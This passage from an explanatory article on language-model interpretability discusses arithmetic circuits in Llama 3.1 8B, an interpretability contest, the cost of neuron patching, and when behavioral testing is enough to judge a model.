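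Noise alone could also reduce the measured overlap between the Italian and numeral circuits, because the models are nearly always wrong in Italian and the researchers derived the Italian circuit mostly from wrong answers. In a follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, they chose problems so that accuracy was 80 percent in every format, and each format's circuit then predicted success on individual problems in all the others. A circuit found on 1,600 correctly solved numeral problems also predicted success on problems written in words, while one found on 400 failed problems hardly did. These results fit an approach in which researchers find a circuit on solved items and test it on failed ones.

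The study identifies neurons but not the procedure they carry out, so it doesn't show whether a model adds by rules or by rotation. It does let researchers assess whether a capacity generalizes using something they can measure before they have the right answers.

A harder version of this test is under way as a contest, proposed in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Participants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In an early trial, a probe was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As with entropy, signs of uncertainty did better than a simple reading of the model's activity. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on unfamiliar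 prompts, perhaps because earlier work had already identified the relevant steps in their tasks.

### Costs, and when behavior is enough

Joint studies require a lot of computation. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 14,000 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, so patching them one at a time would take about 450,000 runs for a single problem. The approximation used for the format study needs only two forward runs and one backward run, but researchers then have to confirm its results by real patching. Wang tested behavior in 11 models and patched only five, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters, partly because of the computation required.

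Longer tasks add difficulties that more computing power does not remove. Barez and colleagues note that most methods trace the computation behind a single token, and that it remains hard to summarize what produces a behavior spread over many tokens. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an agent's mistakes build up over many steps.

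Behavioral tests are enough when the question is only how often a model succeeds on tasks that researchers can sample. Suppose a company wants a model to add invoices with amounts of up to six digits. If the model gets 1,000 randomly chosen invoices right, its error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, and the company does not need to know how it adds. The estimate no longer applies if the company switches to a different kind of invoice.

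Behavioral tests can also decide between explanations that predict different answers. If one explanation is that a model picks the last location mentioned, testing it by reversing the order of two sentences takes less work than any patch. Tracing the mechanism becomes worth the effort when the remaining explanations predict the same answers on every item anyone can write, or when the model will face situations that nobody can sample in advance.
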